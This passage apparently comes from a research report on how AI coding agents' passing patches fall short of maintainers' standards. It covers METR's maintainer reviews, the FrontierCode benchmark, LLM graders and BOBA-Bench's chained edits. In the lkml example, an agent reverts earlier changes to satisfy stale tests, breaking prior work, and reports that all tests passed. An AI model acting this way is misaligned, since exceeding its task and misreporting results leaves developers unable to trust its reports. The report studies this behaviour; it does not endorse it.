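| Model justifies each change | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Revert while the agent's tests pass | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Revert while the agent's and existing tests pass | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The rows cover different patches, because many agents left no tests that Goel and colleagues could rerun separately. Even so, they show that reverting blocks finds more excess code but breaks about one working patch in nine, usually by deleting code that no available test runs. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests first passed made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

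Automatic deletion breaks one patch in nine, which is too many. A project could instead flag for the reviewer any blocks that can be removed without making a test fail. Each one is either unnecessary or untested, so the author can remove it or add a test.

#### Size and scope as evidence

Counting changed lines is far easier than measuring what share of them was needed, and the count has some value as a warning. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review and were more likely to contain defects. But the size of a change is a poor guide to which code is unnecessary. They also found that 2,607 of the agents' 14,591 code blocks lay outside every function the developers had changed, which is a rough sign that an edit went beyond its task.

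They then tested how well two measures could identify those blocks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Block size scored 0.478, no better than guessing. Whether the tests needed the block scored 0.718, which is useful but far from decisive, because 57% of the blocks that the tests didn't need were inside functions that the developers had also changed.

Checking a patch's scope is better than checking its length, because a strict line limit could reward the wrong edit, such as Claude 2's short but poorly placed fix for Requests. The FrontierCode benchmark also has a rule about scope. A maintainer still has to decide whether a change outside the expected place belongs in the patch.

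## What maintainers say about passing patches

Extra tests, detectors and measures of scope each check for one kind of fault. A maintainer considers all these faults together, along with how much trouble the code will cause later. The most direct way to find out whether passing patches are acceptable is therefore to ask maintainers whether they would merge them.

### METR's experiment

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had its own staff review one model's patches for 18 tasks and compared their verdicts with the test results. The tasks were large, with human-written solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average. The reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and the review wasn't blind.

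For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a tool for producing documentation) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). They reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 reference patches, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are much smaller than the earlier ones, averaging about 17 changed lines. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

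METR put each patch into a private copy of the project on GitHub, as the code stood when the issue was open. It first deleted any debugging files the agents had left behind, since nobody had told the agents to clean up. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They often saw the same issue several times, because several models had attempted it. METR checked for this and found no sign that it made them harsher or more lenient over time.

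METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. They worked without the project's automatic tests and linters, which are hard to run on such an old version of the code, and relied on METR's assurance that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also ignored whether a patch included its own tests, which favoured the agents. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

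The main results count every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without a review. This could undercount the agents' acceptable patches, because the tests sometimes reject good work. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that wrongly failed patches can't explain much of the result.

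### Correcting for disagreement between reviewers

Each of the 47 reference patches had already satisfied somebody, since the projects had merged them all. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An agent that wrote exactly what the original developers wrote would therefore have scored 68%, so METR divides every acceptance rate by that figure:

```
corrected score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68
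```

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected score is 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every reference patch passes the tests.

Before the correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 34.9 percentage points below the test scores. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Those gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

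| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 58% | 58% |
| Maintainers accept | 23% | 33% |

The maintainers accepted about two in five of the passing AI patches and about two in three of the human ones. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the correction.

The correction assumes that the rejected reference patches were good and were turned down by chance, but some of the rejections may have been deserved. The patches are old, and a project's standards can rise, or a second reader may notice a flaw that the first one missed. In that case, dividing by 0.68 overstates the agents' scores, and the true gap is nearer 35 points than 24. The correction could also be too small, because a maintainer who recognised a patch that was already in the project would be more likely to accept it. Because the 68% comes from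 only 47 patches, sampling error alone could put the real rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and a score of 34% would then be corrected to anything from 62% down to 42%.

METR also uses a measure that depends less on how strict the reviewer was. It counts a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the reference patches reached that level, so this is a fairly low bar for human work. The models' scores on this measure were still only about half their test scores. If the maintainers had mostly objected to small details, far more of the AI patches should have cleared this bar.

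### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch. It could fail at its core function, either by not resolving the issue or by having bugs of its own. It could break other code. Or it could work but have poor code quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR put rejections without a recorded reason in a fourth group.

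The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without doing what they were supposed to do. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on quality, so the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's patches were clearly worse in quality than those from the Anthropic models of the time.

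Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches are wrong. Maintainers reject a much larger share, partly because they also reject code that works.

The gap also varied between projects. After correction, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether pytest is harder for agents or that maintainer is stricter.

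### How far the result reaches

METR's experiment measures how misleading a test score is when read as the share of issues an agent can resolve without help. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems.

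To show how misleading the test scores were, METR converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

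The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Within scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current ones may do better. In a different setting, though, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

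### Turning maintainers' judgement into a score

A panel of maintainers is slow, and METR would have to pay one again for every new model. Maintainers could instead write down once what they would accept, and those criteria could then be applied automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built this way. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and trains models for it, so it is grading its own products alongside its competitors'.

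More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, drawing on 36 projects and spending over 40 hours on each task. The full set, Extended, has 150 tasks. Main contains the hardest 100, and Diamond contains the hardest 50. The task descriptions are short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because an agent is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants from the same information a human contributor would have.

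FrontierCode judges each patch on six criteria:

| Criterion | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests |
| It breaks nothing else | Commands that must finish without an error |
| It passes the project's build, linter and style checks | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the base revision |
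| The patch stays within its task | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model grades it against a written instruction |

The second and third rows resemble the comparison with the base revision that a project can already run. The last three rows cover things SWE-bench doesn't score.

The fourth rule is the easiest to copy. A test that passes on the old code can't show that the edit fixed anything, and agents rarely check this: Goel and colleagues found a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it in only 8.7% of the patches that edited tests. But a test that calls a function added by the edit will fail on the old code no matter what it checks, so the rule removes only some useless tests.

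The scope rule can limit the files a patch touches, the number of lines it changes or the growth of the codebase. It can also use a language model to check that a change stays inside a particular function. These limits are likely to be fairer than a single limit on changed lines for every edit, because the person who sets them maintains the project and knows the task.

Hidden tests can require a name that isn't in the task description, as the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench does. For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode has a language model edit the tests to match the names and wording in the agent's code, then runs them normally. This should keep many correct patches from failing, but it could also let a wrong patch pass if the model mistakes a fault for a difference in wording.

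Some of a task's criteria are blockers, meaning problems that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. The rest are non-blockers, such as minor matters of style. They combine like this:

```
score = 0                                        if any blocker fails
score = weight of items passed / total weight    otherwise
```

A patch passes if it clears all the blockers. The pass rate therefore differs from the score, and Cognition's headline figures are scores.

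### One warning, written two ways

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function adds the prefix `warning:` and sends the message to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++), the channel programs use to report problems.

The difficulty lies in warnings that run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wants the first version below, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

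```
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions compile and print the same text, so no test of the output could distinguish them, and neither contains anything an ordinary static analyser would flag. But the second works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to `std::cerr`. If somebody later redirects warnings to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The task was meant to give the project one place to control its warnings, and the second version leaves part of each message outside that control.

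The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. That decision is defensible, but the task description asks for the new function to be used for every warning and doesn't mention multi-line messages. Another maintainer might have treated the problem as a non-blocker, and the patch would have lost only part of its score. On a real project, either maintainer could have left a comment and had the corrected version a minute later.

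### FrontierCode's scores and versions

Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the best level. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on Diamond with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond, 16% on Main and 37% on Extended.

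A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed the same Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the Main set of version 1.1. The model hadn't changed, so the 12-point rise must come from the benchmark or from the way Cognition ran it. At least the rules on internet use are different, since version 1.1 allows ordinary use of the web but gives zero to a run that looked up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Scores from the June version shouldn't be compared directly with later ones.

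Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the benchmark and gives eight models' scores on both 1.1 and 2.0. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
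| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Version 2.0 has larger tasks than 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and it has 43% more blockers. The extra blockers would lower scores even if the patches were just as good, because a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A model that satisfies each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all of them on 60% of tasks with ten blockers and on 49% of tasks with fourteen.

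Many of the criteria in the new version test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when similar code nearby has the same bug, and the agent has to find and fix both. A good colleague would do this, but Yao and colleagues' experience with the Textual task shows that an unstated requirement can also be one that only the reference patch's author had in mind.

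*Introducing SWE-2* (2026) clearly shows Cognition's commercial interest, since it opens by advertising the model's FrontierCode score and a lower price than a close competitor's. SWE-2 fell from third among the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0, but the table gives little reason to suspect that Cognition had tuned it to the old tasks. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, whose score fell by about as much, so SWE-2 leads it by about six points on both versions.

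A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Lu and colleagues describe careful quality control, in which each task's author tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the criteria unfairly reject it. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the article the 81% refers to misclassifications in general, which would include correct patches that fail. Outsiders can't determine which description is right without access to the tasks.

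In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, the tests' hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers. FrontierCode publishes a description of its methods but not the material an auditor would need. Epoch AI labels its page on FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

Lu and colleagues also don't report how the code that the projects originally merged would score on FrontierCode, so the benchmark has no equivalent of METR's 68%. That code might not score well. Cognition's reference solution differs from it in 60% of the tasks in the first version and 80% of those in 2.0, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding faults in the originals. A score of 13.4% on Diamond would look less dismal if the human patches had scored 50%. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models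 than to estimating what share of an agent's work a project would accept.

### How far a model can stand in for a maintainer

FrontierCode relies on language models to grade style. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often a model agrees with people, and the usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
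```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), two people looked at 50 pairs of pull requests and decided whether the second directly fixed a problem in the first. They agreed on 45 pairs, or 90%. Given how often each answer was chosen, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.77.

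Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the same question about thousands of pairs. On a fresh sample of pairs involving agents' pull requests, its agreement with a person had a kappa of 0.78, as good as the agreement between the two people. But the question was narrow and the model could see the evidence. Deciding whether a patch is acceptable is harder, even for people.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Google studied bugs reported by the company's sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading a variable before it has a value. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches that had passed the relevant test, each using a list of requirements they had written themselves. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.31. They disagreed about what had caused the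 bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable and what the fix needed besides working, and sometimes they misread the code.

The three then compared notes and wrote one shared list for each bug, giving the cause, the requirements, and examples of good and bad fixes. When three new people judged the same 52 patches using those lists, kappa rose to 0.66.

Next, Shi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft such lists for 50 bugs. People had to correct 44 of the drafts. The model then used the corrected lists to judge 115 patches, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three people, who discussed any patch on which they had first disagreed:

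| | Kappa | Valid patches that the model accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 patches on which people agreed from the start | 0.75 | 94% | 80% |
| All 115 patches | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |

The model rarely rejected a valid patch, but about a third of the patches it accepted were invalid. It could save reviewers time by filtering out bad patches, as long as a person still read the ones it accepted. It did worst on patches that people disagreed about, where a substitute for human raters would be most useful. The raters were some of the researchers, not the maintainers of the code.

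A different judge made the opposite mistake, rejecting good solutions. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) studied merge conflicts, which arise when two people have changed the same lines and somebody has to combine their changes. A model judged proposed solutions by comparing them with the developer's own. On 292 cases that people had labelled, it accepted no bad solutions but missed 35% of the good ones. This perfect record on bad solutions didn't carry over to faults of another kind. When the model graded solutions written by language models, it accepted four of the five that failed a simple automatic check of the code's structure, though a parser would have caught all five.

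Accuracy figures for such judges can also mislead. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, gave Claude 3 Opus a patch and a hidden test and asked whether the test would pass. It was right 84.8% of the time, but about 85% of the tests passed, so a judge that always answered "pass" would have done about as well. The model recognised only about one in ten of the tests that failed. A current model would probably do better, but the same comparison is worth making whenever most of the patches being judged are good.

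None of these experiments compares a model's verdicts with maintainers' merge decisions, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often their graders agree with the maintainers who wrote the criteria. The available evidence supports giving a model one specific question at a time, such as whether every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`, and using ordinary programs for anything they can check. Somebody who knows the project still has to choose the questions, and Google's 44 corrected drafts suggest that questions chosen by a model need checking.

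### Taste and local convention

Three people at Google couldn't agree on what makes a patch valid, so a maintainer's refusal may reflect the maintainer more than the code. Four reviewers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, which suggests that their judgments are imprecise. Real merge decisions also depend on more than the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) used the features of pull requests to predict which ones projects merged, and found that the submitter's attributes were the most important group of features, for both people and agents. That doesn't prove favouritism, since experienced contributors presumably write better patches, but it does mean that ordinary merge rates are a poor measure of code quality.

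METR's baseline addresses part of this objection. If reviewers are equally strict about everyone's code, their strictness lowers acceptance of human and agent patches alike, and the correction removes the effect. It doesn't remove the effect of preferences that count mainly against agents. For example, if models write longer comments than people do, a maintainer who dislikes long comments will reject more AI patches than human ones, and the models' corrected score will still be lower as a result.

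Blinding made METR's maintainers less likely to reject a patch simply because a machine had written it. METR acknowledges that they may still have guessed which patches were AI-written, because such code often has a recognisable style, and that they may have remembered some of the human patches.

Written criteria make reviewers more consistent, raising kappa from 0.31 to 0.66, but that consistency isn't evidence that the criteria are right. When Shi and colleagues' original raters judged the same patches twice, once with their own list and once with a colleague's, their agreement with themselves was only 0.35 to 0.49, so the verdict depended heavily on who had written the list. FrontierCode's scores also depend on who set the criteria. They are repeatable because one maintainer's preferences are fixed for each task, and a different maintainer might have fixed different ones.

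Even so, taste can't account for most of the gap METR found between the models' test scores and their scores from reviewers. Some of the rejected patches didn't work or broke other code. When a patch had to be only 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' review scores were still about half their test scores. Most human patches judged by the same reviewers met that standard.

Judgments of a patch should also take local convention into account. Maintainers have to read the code alongside everything else in the project, and a patch that ignores the project's habits slows them down even if another project would have welcomed it. But it's unfair to penalize an agent for breaking a convention it had no way of knowing. A project can write its conventions down where the agent will read them, as FrontierCode does with its guidelines on testing and style, and ask for a revision when a patch breaks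 an unwritten one.

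## Experiments with long sequences of edits

Each accepted edit becomes part of the code that the next edit starts from. Most of the studies so far gave an agent sound code and collected only one patch, so they couldn't measure harm that appears later. An accepted edit may contain an unnoticed error that later edits rely on. It may also work correctly but make the code harder to change, as with the redundant conversion function that Claude 2 added to scikit-learn. To measure these effects, researchers have to keep the agent working on the code it has already edited and test that code after every edit.

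### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon, does this with the histories of real projects. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench (November 2026), has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from 140 open-source Python projects. They built the chains in four steps:

1. Go through a project's commits in order and group neighbouring ones until the group changes both code and tests. Keep the group as a request only if the developers' change turned at least one of the new tests from failing to passing.
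2. Have a language model describe the required behaviour, using the new tests, the commit messages and any linked issues, but not the developers' code.
3. Have three models from different companies compare the description with the tests, and rewrite it until all three accept it.
4. Join 20 consecutive requests and check that the developers' own patches pass every test at every step.

The agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, so only the code carries over from earlier requests. After each request, the benchmark runs the project's original tests and the hidden tests for every request so far, without giving the agent the results. It leaves out any tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete.

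A chain counts as complete if the code passes all these tests after request 20. Ten models each made eight attempts at every chain:

| Model | Chain complete | Complete with no error on the way | Broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
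| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The average completion rate is 51%. Cuadron and Gupta contrast this with the 95% of requests that the same agents complete one at a time, but much of the difference would appear even if errors were independent. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets twenty in a row right only 36% of the time. On average, the agents complete about 40% of chains without any error. The fall from 95% to 51% therefore doesn't show that one error makes the next more likely.

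Errors tended to stay in the code. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again, and those that did usually recovered within one or two requests.

### How agents break their own features

Most of the broken tests covered behaviour that the agent had added itself. Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to sort the failures from the first attempts by cause. It attributed 1,329 to damage to existing behaviour, and 1,251 of these broke a test that had been passing. In 1,111 of those (89%), the broken tests included some for an earlier request in the same chain. Checking only the new feature would miss much of this damage. In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the first error broke only older behaviour, while all the new request's tests passed.

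One case comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. In Python, a decorator is a line above a function that hands the function to other code. Request 8 asked for three decorators, and request 9 asked for a way to combine them. In simplified form:

```
@app.argument("name")    # request 8: registers a command by itself
def greet(): ...

@app.command("greet")    # request 9: decorators can be combined
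@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...
```

GPT-5.6 Sol completed request 8. On request 9, it searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. The latest commit, which was its own work on request 8, had just added the decorators, and the model concluded that there was nothing to protect. It rewrote `argument` so that it only stored information for `command` to use, and the combined form worked. But a function with `@app.argument` alone no longer became a command, and two tests from request 8 failed.

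The error is understandable, because request 9 states that `command` completes the registration and doesn't mention a decorator used alone. Across all models, 12 of the 24 graded attempts at this request passed. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the mistake, while Claude Opus 4.8 made it in all eight of its attempts.

A visible test for request 8 would have shown the agent the problem. Real projects normally keep the tests for finished features, but BOBA-Bench hides them, and agents are instructed not to modify tests. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the code. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the next requests rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, although part of that gain came from names and conventions revealed by the tests. The regression rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be in a project with good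 tests.

### Sound code and broken code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents write code that is harder to build on than developers' code. They gave agents the same request starting either from the developers' code or from the agent's own code after 4, 9 or 14 earlier requests, each retried until it passed its tests. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than on developers' code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged about one point lower.

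The true gap may be somewhat larger. The comparison includes only code that eventually passed all the tests, so it leaves out cases in which the agent's own design kept it from passing. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains late in the project because a model failed a test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code. They may be right that those tests presupposed the developers' implementation, but the rule removes the kind of case that would have widened the gap.

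They then tested what happens after an unreported error. With five models, when the agent submitted a request as finished but its code failed the hidden tests, they gave it the next request anyway. The agent failed the new request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed.

Some of this difference could arise because hard requests come in clusters. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried the same requests on the developers' code from that point in the project's history:

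| Model | Fails on own code with an undetected error | Fails on developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Requests on broken code failed about twice as often for two of the models and more than four times as often for Kimi K3, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. Since sound agent-written code raised the failure rate by only about a point, most of the extra failures must be related to the error rather than to who wrote the code.

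Earlier errors also seem to make later ones more likely. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was failing, and on 78.1% when three or more were. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and chains with three or more failures probably contain harder requests.

If faulty code causes the later failures, the gap should be smaller when the next request doesn't touch that code. It was still 14 to 26 points in those cases, although with wide margins of error. The new feature may depend on the faulty code without changing it, or the agent may have misunderstood the project in a way that affects both requests.

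### Why the agents don't notice

The agents ran tests on 97% of requests, and 59% of their failures came after a passing run, so carelessness about testing doesn't explain the failures. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Those two groups overlap heavily, so the rates could hardly have differed much, but a passing run before submission still gives little assurance. An agent that has misread a request is likely to write tests with the same misreading. In at least 43 of 300 sampled failures from earlier runs, though, the agent's own test output had named a test that it later failed, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing.

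To test whether a second agent would do better, Cuadron and Gupta had all ten models review finished work. For each model, they paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests. The reviewers didn't know which model had written the code, but they could run it and write tests.

The models reviewing the implementations were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most accepted nearly everything. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it rejected 58% of the correct implementations and 60% or less of the wrong ones. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models', even though nothing identified the author. Presumably a mistake looks reasonable to a model that would have made it too.

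The 53% doesn't measure the accuracy of AI code review in general, because every wrong implementation in the trial had already satisfied the agent that wrote it, so the obvious errors were mostly gone. When a hidden test required something the request didn't state, no reviewer could have known the code was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Shi and colleagues' trial, but it had a human-corrected list of requirements. Without such a list, an agent's approval of another agent's work is weak evidence that the next edit can safely build on that work.

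### What one message repairs

Agents recover some of the loss when told they have made an error. Cuadron and Gupta reran all the chains. Whenever a request left one of the chain's hidden tests failing, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. It had no chance to repair the code after request 20.

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and three of the ten were small enough to be due to chance. In separate trials with five models, requests that followed a successful repair failed about as rarely as those that followed a request completed correctly the first time.

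The repairs also increased the share of attempts in which the agent broke a passing test, from an average of 35% to 41%. The share rose for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent making a repair starts a new conversation, so it has to work out again what the code does before it can find the error.

Giving Claude Opus 5.5 a more detailed message helped more than repeating the bare one. It repaired 44.5% of its errors in one round when the message named the failing tests. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in up to four rounds. But the more detailed message also led it to break passing tests more often, in 12.0% of repair rounds compared with 7.2% with the bare one.

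A real checker will sometimes be wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message after some requests that had passed. For the models with finished results, false alarms on one in ten correct requests made no clear difference to completion. When half of the correct requests drew a false alarm, Claude Opus 5.5 lost everything it had gained from the messages. Between 3.5% and 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs broke a passing test, which is a reason to confirm a failure before asking an agent to fix it.

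### How many failures are the benchmark's fault

A language model wrote the requests, and no person has yet checked whether they contain everything the tests demand. Before the trials, two models tried each request on the developers' code. Neither ever solved about one in five of the requests that ended up in the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta kept these requests because they found no gap in the descriptions. In the chains, agents passed them only 1 to 4 points less often than the others, so these requests can't explain much of the result.

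The model that sorted the 4,787 failures from the first attempts by cause marked a third as possible benchmark faults. A second model then reran the suspicious and unexplained cases. It attributed 795 to the tests, about one in six of all the failures, and 743 to the agent, and left 195 undecided. The one-in-six figure is a rough estimate, because two models that labelled the same failures in an earlier trial chose the same cause only 55% of the time.

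For 96% of the failures, another model or another attempt got the same request right, so nearly all the requests are possible. They may still be unfair, because an agent can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the developers.

The benchmark can also mislead agents. In lkml, a library that reads and writes the data-modelling language LookML, requests 2 and 3 removed a colon from part of the output. The hidden tests reflected this change, but the visible tests still expected the colon. On request 4, Claude Fable 5 found two visible tests failing, put the colon back, which broke requests 2 and 3, and reported that all the tests passed. The agent went beyond its request, and the nine other models left the colon alone, but in a real project somebody would have updated the visible tests.

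Unfair tests lower the completion rates, since a single one can fail a whole chain. They might also exaggerate the effect of building on broken code. For example, a test might require a name that the request doesn't mention, and the next request's tests might use the same name. An agent that chose a different name would fail both requests, but it would pass the second if it started from the developers' code, which already uses the required name. This would look like an error spreading from one edit to the next. The measured effect is probably too large for unfair tests to explain all of it, but nobody has measured how much they explain.

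### Programs that get untidier

BOBA-Bench measures only whether the code works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also measures how untidy the code becomes. It has 36 problems with 196 steps in all. The agent starts from an empty folder, writes a program, and extends it at each later step without seeing the tests or its earlier conversations.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later steps add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone has to rework it repeatedly.

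Orlanski and colleagues use two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions:

```
mass(f)  = complexity(f) × √lines(f)
erosion  = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
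```

Complexity here is cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a function. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have 5 × 5 = 25 each, so erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%. The cut-off at 10 makes this measure easy to satisfy, because dividing the large function into three simpler ones would reduce erosion to zero even if the program were no easier to follow.

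Fifteen models attempted the problems. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Almost all of the increase in verbosity came from duplication. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote a separate, nearly identical block of code for each of seven command-line options.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects:

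| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The comparison is suggestive at best. The agents wrote new command-line tools, while many of the projects were mature libraries. Orlanski and colleagues based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the verbosity measure is more likely to detect agents' bad habits than people's. They also report that erosion grew five times faster per step in agents' programs, but an agent's step is a whole new feature and a project's is one of up to 30 sampled commits.

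The agents' programs usually didn't work fully either. No model completed any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8% of the steps. It passed all the tests for the new features on 28.1%, so in nearly half of those cases something from an earlier step was failing.

#### Telling agents to write cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction that lists the kinds of wasteful and over-complicated code to avoid. "Steps passed" means that every test passed, including those from earlier steps:

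| Model | Instruction | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
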